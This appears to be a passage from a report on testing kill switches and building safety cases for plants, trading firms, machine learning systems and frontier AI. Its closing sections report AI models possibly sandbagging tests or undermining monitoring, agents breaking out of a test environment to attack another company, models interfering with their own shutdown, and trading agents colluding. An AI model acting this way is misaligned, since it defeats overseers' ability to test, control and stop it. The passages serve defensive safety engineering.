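Some causes disable both valves, such as dirt in the pipe or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause β. If β is 10 per cent, the PFD becomes

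0.9² × (λ*T*)²/3 + 0.1 × λ*T*/2 = 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096

The second valve now makes the shutdown only nine times more reliable, and over 90 per cent of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. The result therefore depends heavily on β, which people often guess. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives values for β based on operating experience in the petroleum industry.

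The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) allow a comparison of the usual arrangements. The figures below use the same λ and β, with a complete test every year and no allowance for repair time:

| Arrangement | PFD |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 |
| Two channels, and both must act | 0.0175 |
| Two channels, and either can act | 0.00096 |
| Three channels, and any two must act | 0.0011 |

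Two-out-of-three voting is almost as reliable as two channels that can each act alone, and it causes far fewer false trips.

Technicians can also make a pair of valves more reliable by testing them six months apart instead of on the same day. Each valve still gets one test a year, but testing one or the other now reveals a shared fault within six months. In the example, this roughly halves the PFD, to 0.0005. Testing the valves separately also avoids the problem with the Deepwater Horizon's two control pods, where a test could succeed with one pod dead.

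### What 299 successful tests prove

The calculated PFD is only as accurate as the failure rate used to calculate it. A company can instead try the stop function many times and count the failures. If the stop works in all of 299 independent trials, the zero-failure bound explained earlier supports a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If it fails once, the company would have to run more trials or make a weaker claim.

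A single valve tested once a year would need 299 years to complete 299 tests. A company with 300 similar valves in similar service could collect that many results in one year. A trading firm could run its kill switch 299 times overnight in a test environment.

But 299 trials on one day show little about ageing. If a valve has been sticking since last winter, the first trial may free it, and the next 298 will then succeed. Only the first trial resembles an emergency, so technicians should record its result before they clean or grease anything. Repeated trials are better for finding intermittent faults, such as two programs occasionally interfering with each other.

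### Kinds of test

Cheap tests can run often but cover only part of the stop function:

| Test | What people do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component check | Measure a battery or move one valve | A dead or worn part | Faults in how the parts work together |
| Simulation | Run a model of the system and its stop function | A stop that has the wrong effect in an unusual state | Wrong wiring, or old code on one server |
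| Fault injection | Disconnect a sensor, freeze a program or delay a message on purpose | Whether the stop still works when something else has failed | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Staff drill | Give the staff on duty a realistic alarm without warning | Ignored alerts, or confusion about who may press the button | Whether the equipment responds |
| End-to-end test on a copy | Trigger the stop and follow it to its final effect | Gaps between components | Differences between the copy and the real system |
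| Live end-to-end stop | Trigger the stop in the working system | Most of the above, under that day's conditions | What happens under worse conditions |

Stopping the live system provides the best evidence that the installed kill switch works. But these tests normally take place on quiet days, when stopping is easiest, so simulation and fault injection have to cover more difficult conditions.

### What counts as a pass

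Testers should write down the pass criteria, including the maximum stopping time, before the test. Otherwise they can pass a kill switch that takes nine seconds, even if that is too slow, because it did stop the system.

The test should measure how long the kill switch takes to remove the danger, and the time budget sets the limit. The driverless shuttle fails if it takes more than 10 metres to stop, even if the brakes responded quickly.

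**Completeness.** A kill switch has to stop everything it should. One that cancels 1,999 of 2,000 orders has failed, because the remaining order may be on a server that the switch doesn't reach.

A test should also check the state in which the kill switch leaves the system. In a plant, someone checks that pressure and temperature are falling. In a trading firm, someone compares the firm's positions with the exchange's records. A robotaxi fails the test if it stops within its distance limit but across a tram line.

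The system must stay stopped until an authorised person restarts it, and it must not then carry out instructions left over from before the stop. A machine that starts moving again when power returns could injure the person repairing it.

British banking rules cover most of this question for trading. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018) expects firms to have manual and automated kill switches that require manual intervention before trading restarts. The firm must decide what happens to outstanding orders and name the people who may restart trading. It must also assess periodically whether the switches work as intended, including how fast they act. People who did not write the code should do the testing, and the test record should list any material differences between the test environment and the real one.

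The PRA does not define "periodically". American brokers get even less guidance. In an undated list of questions, FINRA's *High Frequency Trading* asks firms to describe "any periodic testing" of their kill switches, so a firm could answer that it does none.

### A test plan for a trading firm

A hypothetical firm runs algorithms that send orders through eight servers to six exchanges, with up to 2,000 orders waiting at once. Its kill switch must block new orders and cancel all waiting ones within five seconds.

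The firm should first calculate whether the switch can cancel all waiting orders fast enough. If the exchanges accept 500 cancellations a second in total, cancelling 2,000 orders takes four seconds. If the switch starts cancelling before it has blocked new orders, and a faulty algorithm adds 300 a second, the number of waiting orders falls by only 200 a second and clearing them takes ten seconds. The firm's own message limit could also slow the switch, because cancellations count towards it. At a limit of 100 messages a second, cancelling the 2,000 orders would take 20 seconds. Engineers can find these problems by calculation, but they need a test to show whether the settings on the servers match the ones they used.

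| Test | When | What happens | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated runs on a copy | Every night, and before any software release | 299 stops against simulated exchanges, with injected faults such as a frozen server or a lost connection | No new orders after the block, and every order accounted for within five seconds |
| Small live test | Every month | One small order from each server to each exchange, 48 in all, then the kill switch | The exchanges' records account for all 48 within five seconds |
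| Staff drill | Every three months, unannounced | The duty manager sees a simulated algorithm out of control | The manager presses the switch within two minutes without asking for permission |
| Full live stop | Every year, late on a quiet day | The switch stops all trading, and staff restart it | The criteria above, with correct positions and no old orders after the restart |

In the small live test, a few orders may result in trades before the cancellation arrives. If two do, the exchanges' records should show 46 cancelled orders and two trades, and the firm's records should match. A mismatch means the test failed, even if no money is lost, because in a real emergency the firm wouldn't know what it owned.

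Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them can be illegal market manipulation, so the firm should test the kill switch with orders that it is willing to see filled, and clear the test with its compliance staff and the exchanges. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that firms already send small pilot trades to the live market to check new algorithms, so testing the kill switch in some of those trials would be a small addition.

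An exchange's own test facility is a partial substitute. *RTS 7* (2015), a draft of the EU rules for trading venues, would require exchanges to keep testing strictly separate from live trading or allow it only outside trading hours. An out-of-hours test on the real connections could use all 2,000 orders, but it wouldn't show how the switch performs in a busy market.

The monthly interval follows from a rough estimate. Suppose a hidden fault disables some part of this kill switch about once every two years, mostly because of changes elsewhere in the firm. With one complete test a year, the average chance that the switch would fail when needed is about 0.21. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.02 and weekly tests to 0.005. Weekly tests are worthwhile if someone has automated the comparison with the exchanges' records, but probably not if two people need a morning to do it.

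The drill has the loosest time limit in the plan and affects the size of the loss most. If a faulty algorithm loses £1 million a minute, a switch that takes ten seconds instead of five adds £83,000 to the firm's loss. A manager who spends ten minutes looking for someone senior enough to approve the stop adds £10 million.

### Which changes call for a new test?

EU rules require trading firms to retest an algorithm or trading system after a material change. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting:

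| Type of change | ESMA's examples, in short |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity |
| Execution | Order types, the splitting of orders, or routing |
| Scope | New instruments, exchanges or asset classes |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic or alert triggers |
| Outside dependencies | A new supplier or data feed, or changes to trading systems or access |
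| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine learning components |

The table lists kill switch logic under risk controls, but a firm should use the whole table to decide when to retest the switch. If the invented firm adds a seventh exchange without updating the kill switch, the switch will cancel orders only at the original six. A new order type that needs a different cancellation message creates the same problem. Knight's running count of shares failed in a similar way.

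Small changes can also add up to a material one without triggering a test, and ESMA wants firms to guard against this. The PRA objects to splitting a large change into small ones that get lighter testing. Some firms in the FCA's review look back through their changes for any they should have classed as material, which is a good way to check whether the definition works. Testing on a fixed schedule provides a backstop, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

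ESMA expects firms to test pre-trade controls before deployment, after a major change to the algorithm behind them, and after an incident or market shift that suggests they may no longer work. Firms should also record how often each control triggers. A count of zero over a year could mean that all the orders were fine or that the control is disconnected. The firm can find out which by sending the control an order that it should reject.

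### Test intervals in power grids

The best documented intervals are for the relays that protect North American power grids. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* sets a maximum for each type of component:

| Component | Longest interval | What technicians verify |
|---|---|---|
| Relay without self-monitoring | 6 years | Settings, measurements, and inputs and outputs, or calibration for older types |
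| Relay that checks itself and raises an alarm | 12 years | Settings, measurements, and inputs and outputs |
| Trip coil, which opens the circuit breaker | 6 years, with or without monitoring | That it can operate the breaker |
| Communications link without monitoring | 4 months, then 6 years for a fuller check | That it works, then its signal quality and connections |
| Lead-acid battery without monitoring | 4 months, then 18 months for a fuller check | Voltage, then the charger and connections |
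| Alarm path without monitoring | 12 years | That the alarm reaches a place where someone can act on it |

A self-monitoring relay reveals most failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose a relay has the same failure rate as the valve and detects 90 per cent of its own faults. If it is tested every 12 years, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.01, compared with 0.05 for an unmonitored relay tested every six years. The longer test interval does not apply to trip coils, so somebody still has to show that each coil can open its breaker.

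The gap between tests can be almost a year longer than the stated interval, because the count starts on 1 January after the last test. If technicians tested a relay in early January 2020, a six-year interval runs from the start of 2021 to the end of 2026, nearly seven years after the test.

Utilities may also set their own intervals from test results. They need a group of at least 60 similar components and results from at least 30 of them. The interval must keep recorded faults to no more than 4 per cent of the components maintained, which allows one fault in 30. One fault in 30 is compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 15 per cent, so the first 30 results are weak evidence for a longer interval. The utility has to repeat the analysis every year, which gradually corrects an interval that was set too long because the early results were unusually good.

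Version 6 dates from 2015. NERC released a draft of version 7 for comment in 2023, but MRO, one of its regional bodies, was still publishing guidance on version 6 in May 2026.

### Plants, exchanges and rockets

Fully closing a shutdown valve stops production, so many plants also use a partial-stroke test, which moves the valve a small part of the way and back. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it closes completely or seals tightly. If a partial test every three months finds 60 per cent of the example valve's faults, and a full test every five years finds the rest, the PFD is about 0.019, compared with 0.044 for the full test alone. The partial tests don't require any additional shutdowns.

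Regulation SCI, the SEC's rule on the technology behind securities markets, requires American exchanges and similar bodies to have disaster recovery plans and test them. The plans must be designed to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and trading by the next business day, according to the eCFR, the online version of the federal rules. Exchanges must test the plans with selected member firms at least once every 12 months and coordinate the tests across the industry (FindLaw, *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements*).

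These tests cover restarting, which kill switch tests often neglect, but the rule on testing with members doesn't require anyone to try a kill switch. The exchanges and many of their largest members already connect for a joint test outside normal trading, so they could add a kill switch trial at little cost.

Engineers can't run a live end-to-end test of a rocket's destruct system, because the test would destroy the rocket. They test its electronics before launch with the explosives disconnected or replaced by a simulator, and fire sample charges separately. These tests can show that the command arrives and that charges of that type explode. They don't show how long a whole rocket takes to break up, which was the open question after Starship's first flight.

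### What testing costs

A test can interrupt production, wear out brakes and valves, and leave the system unprotected while it is under way. The last cost is easy to calculate. If technicians bypass the example valve for 8 hours during each test while the plant keeps running, the average chance of having no protection is

λ*T*/2 + 8/*T*

| Interval between tests | From hidden failures | From the bypass | Total |
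|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0007 | 0.0110 | 0.0117 |
| Four months | 0.0029 | 0.0027 | 0.0057 |
| One year | 0.0088 | 0.0009 | 0.0097 |

The best interval here is about four months, and monthly testing is worse than yearly testing. Engineers can reduce the risk from the bypass by testing while the plant is down for other maintenance, or by posting an operator at a manual valve. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) treats downtime from the bypass separately from the probability of failure on demand (PFD), as it does test-independent failures.

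Technicians can also leave the stop function disabled after a test. If they forget to remove the bypass after one test in 100, the function is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, however often they test it. That adds 0.01 to the PFD, more than all the hidden failures add under yearly testing, so a second person should check the reset. Knight's 2011 loss came from a similar oversight after a recovery exercise.

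These drawbacks are a reason to choose tests carefully and sometimes to do fewer full stops, but they are a weak reason for never doing one. If a firm considers a planned stop on a quiet afternoon too dangerous, it has found a serious problem with its stop function, because an emergency stop will come at a worse time.

### Using the results in the safety case

Each test result supports a specific claim, such as "the kill switch clears all orders at all six exchanges within five seconds". The record should give the date, the software version, the conditions, the result of the first attempt and the measured time. If the firm adds a seventh exchange, the claim needs new evidence before trading starts there. The record should also cover real emergency stops, including any that took too long.

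A failed test undermines the safety case's claim that the kill switch works. It also casts doubt on the period since the last successful test, because nobody knows when the fault began. If the monthly live test fails on 1 June, the firm may have been trading without a working kill switch since early May. The firm should fix the fault, find out which change caused it, and consider whether an earlier test in the plan should have caught it.

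Companies can also use test results from many similar devices to check the assumed failure rate. A company with 200 of the example valves should find about 3.5 failures in each yearly round. If the assumed rate were right, it would find 10 or more only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Finding 10 implies a PFD of about 0.026 instead of 0.009, which moves the shutdown from level 2 to level 1 and makes the claim in the safety case false. Testing every four months would bring the PFD back to about 0.009 while engineers look for the cause.

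## What changes when the system is built on machine learning?

A shutdown valve is built to a written specification and, apart from wear, is still the same valve months after it passes its test. Neither is true of software built by machine learning. To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect labelled pictures instead of writing rules. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. If developers retrain the model on new pictures, some of its answers will change.

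### What an ordinary safety case assumes

Engineers normally test a system against written requirements, but some of a trained model's requirements exist only in its training examples. If no training picture shows a person on crutches, nobody has specified that such a person is a pedestrian, and no document records the omission. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between what people intend and what they have specified a "semantic gap". The problem is worst for accidents, because the data contain so few of them.

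Tests also prove less about a learned model. If a valve closes at 8 and 12 bar, an engineer can reasonably assume that it closes at 10, but a learned model can fail between two inputs that it handles safely. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance and is safe at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rain except three separate points. Testers who had chosen slightly different values could have missed all three.

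Testing every condition isn't practical either. Another of their examples is a model that classifies 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than 1 per cent of the time in each combination, testers would need 299 trials of each without a failure, or about 5 million pictures in total. Adding five levels of dirt on the lens raises that to 25 million.

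Retraining can also invalidate evidence from earlier tests. A programmer who corrects one rule can often show which functions use it, but retraining can change numbers throughout the model. Suppose an old model misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test and the retrained one misses 15. If misses among the 50 wheelchair users in the test rose from one to six, the retrained model is more dangerous for them despite missing fewer pedestrians overall.

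### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a trained model. It has six stages, each with an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation that developers complete with their own evidence. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed.

In the scoping stage, engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what the model has to do about them. In one example, the model has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement can be looser if a laser scanner also detects pedestrians. The argument depends on this requirement being right, so the vehicle's own safety case has to justify it.

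The second stage turns the requirement into something testers can measure on the model. For the crossing, the model might have to place each feature within 5 pixels of its true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all permitted lighting and whatever their posture. The measures have to reflect harm. An overall error rate counts all mistakes equally, but reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far worse than reading it as 30.

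In the third stage, data management, developers specify what the data must contain and check it for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men. Developers also need to check the labels. In a study of eye scans, the same model had 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

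The developers train the model on one set of data and test it on another. A separate team collects a third set, the verification data, looking for realistic conditions that might make the model fail. The team keeps this set hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass those particular examples without fixing the general weakness.

In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate models, choose one and log the reasons for their decisions. The log matters because test results don't show how to fix a model. If a model fails in bright sunlight, the developers may have to collect more pictures taken in sunlight.

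The fifth stage is verification with the hidden data, mathematical proof or both. A proof can cover every input within a certain range, but that range may have little to do with real driving conditions. For example, proving that the answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 does little to show that the system will work in rain.

The last stage, deployment, covers the model inside the working system. Engineers predict the model's errors, design the system to tolerate them, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. In one example, the model has to be right in 80 per cent of frames, and the car acts on the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. But errors tend to occur in consecutive frames, as the EvoEye crash monitor's false alarms did.

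### Applying the method

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, a process that produces 34 items of safety evidence. That is a lot of work for one model, and some of it has to be repeated whenever the model changes.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The reward can hide a requirement, as training pictures do. Suppose the designers deduct 1 point for each second in an unsafe zone and half a point for each second of travel. A shortcut that spends 10 seconds in the zone but saves 30 seconds overall gains 5 points, so training favours driving through the zone, even if nobody intended that.

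### When the world no longer matches the data

Drift is a change in operating conditions that makes a model's training data less representative. The shuttle's cameras might have less light on winter mornings, or the city might introduce a new kind of scooter. The correct answer can also change while the inputs look the same. A trading model may have learned that a pattern of orders precedes a price rise, but once enough competitors trade on the pattern, the rise no longer follows.

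Engineers can detect the first kind of drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data. Suppose 20 per cent of the shuttle's training pictures were darker than a certain level, and 35 per cent of recent ones are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the brightness level at which the gap between these two shares is largest. If the training set is very large and nothing has changed, the largest gap for a sample of *n* independent pictures will exceed about 1.36/√*n* only 5 per cent of the time.

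A gap of 0.15 is clear evidence of drift with 1,000 recent pictures, where the limit is 0.043, but inconclusive with 20, where the limit is 0.30. The shuttle could record 1,000 pictures in under two minutes, but they would be far from independent. At one picture a minute, collecting them takes about two working days. This method therefore suits gradual changes, and a sudden snowstorm needs a faster monitor.

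The second kind shows up only when someone compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a model's accuracy falls from 55 to 50 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop requires about 600 independent predictions. A trading algorithm may make that many in a morning. A model that makes one prediction a month about pump failures would need 50 years, so a plant cannot rely on this method alone.

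*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) tested what a vehicle should do when warned that its machine learning model may be wrong. The experiments used a model that reads traffic signs, with the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind fixed at 6 units and the safe distance at 5. Without a monitor, the safety assessment depended only on the model's output and on conditions such as speed, so a confident misreading went uncorrected. With SafeML, a monitor that estimates whether the model can be trusted, the assessment moved to its most conservative state when the monitor rated the output as unreliable.

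One of these warnings was a false alarm, which the paper calls non-disruptive. That is plausible when the gaps between vehicles are constant and adequate, but in dense traffic a needless slowdown could cause trouble. A handful of fixed scenarios cannot show how often that would happen.

### Which evidence survives retraining?

AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. How much of the other evidence they can keep depends on what else has changed. For the shuttle's pedestrian detector, a reasonable division would be:

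| Evidence | More pictures from the same route | Extension to snow | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | Keep | Extend | Keep, after adding the camera's own faults |
| Checks of the training data | Repeat for the new pictures | Repeat for the snow pictures | Repeat |
| Hidden verification data | Keep, if still hidden | Add snow | Record again |
| Test results for the model | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
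| Limits for detecting drift | Recalculate | Recalculate | Recalculate |
| Braking tests | Keep | Repeat on snow | Keep |

In the first case, the argument stays the same and only some evidence is new. Adding snow changes the operating domain, which is part of the top claim, so the developers have to review the argument from the top down. A model that keeps learning while it drives needs a different argument, because every test result comes from a version that is no longer running. Freezing the model between releases avoids this problem.

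Hidden verification data also become less reliable as a test the more they are used. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit ten such models and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The verification team therefore has to limit the number of attempts or keep collecting new data.

Companies that rent a model have less control because the supplier can change the model. They need advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version while they test the new one. ESMA gives retraining as an example of a change that may call for retesting a trading algorithm.

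### AI agents and correlated trading

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as placing orders. Driverless cars already act on their own, and AMLAS can cover their trained components. In the 2025 guidance, cyber security agencies advise against leaving safety decisions in plants to large language models. Most of the recent official statements about agents concern finance.

Agents are not yet doing much trading. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80 per cent had deployed agents but only 2 per cent had given them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings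 are based on 105 full responses, so 2 per cent is about two firms.

The main worry is that many agents could do the same thing at once. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* picked out the warning about correlated behaviour in the Bank's report on AI in the financial system, *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Suppose 20 firms each have an agent that sells £50 million of shares on one day in 20. If the agents act independently, total sales average £50 million a day and almost never get close to £1 billion. If all 20 run on the same model and react alike, the average is unchanged, but they sell £1 billion on one day in 20. Each firm's own limits and safety case would show nothing unusual.

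Portfolio insurance had a similar effect in the crash of 1987. Shared suppliers make this effect more plausible with AI. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest providers of model access account for 54 per cent of the relationships in the survey.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that agents "could amplify volatility in stress", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate herding by agents. They are also considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly reports that Breeden also asked whether firms can "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour.

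The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of whether AI agents might make decisions too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers to work as intended. Some members also worried that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions. Stopping every agent at once would remove buyers as well as sellers, so prices could fall further in a market that relied on agents for most of its buying.

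In September the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month covered agents at different institutions reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

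These are warnings about the future. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) classifies the matter as a hazard because no harm has occurred. Better data may follow, since the FCA plans to extend its incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses. Until then, a firm can trust ordinary pre-trade controls around an agent more than predictions of what the agent will do. A £1 million order limit works the same way whichever model placed the order, and the firm can test it like any other software. The limit doesn't prevent herding, which only someone who sees the whole market can detect.

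### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do this. The same year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. In its scenario, the developers also could not rule out that the model could deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring.

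A valve behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may not. That possibility is a defeater, because 299 successful tests may show only how the model behaves in tests. The safety case then has to rely more on limits to what the model can reach.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that the early work has significant limitations and offer lessons from established safety assurance. Habli knows the weaknesses of the older practice, having helped write AMLAS and the review that found little research on whether safety cases work.

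In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training: that incident, and early signs that the company's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a goal, an "aspirational north star". It says safety cases for AI training will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards,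 operations and the investigation of incidents.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. But the company writes and judges its own safety cases, whereas a British oil platform can't start work until a regulator accepts its operator's safety case.

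OpenAI has also published time limits for stopping. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because the activity stops if staff are still in doubt. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of the command.

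Together, these limits allow about an hour from concern to stop, and the switch itself takes only 1 per cent of that time, so faster decisions would help far more than a faster switch. OpenAI has removed the human delay for one clear danger by having a job stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. The system must therefore have no password, network route or permission that would let it change the kill switch or its settings. A trading agent, for example, could send orders through a gateway that it cannot log in to, where the firm's staff can block and cancel them. The firm can test this by trying to change the gateway's settings from the agent's account, which should fail.
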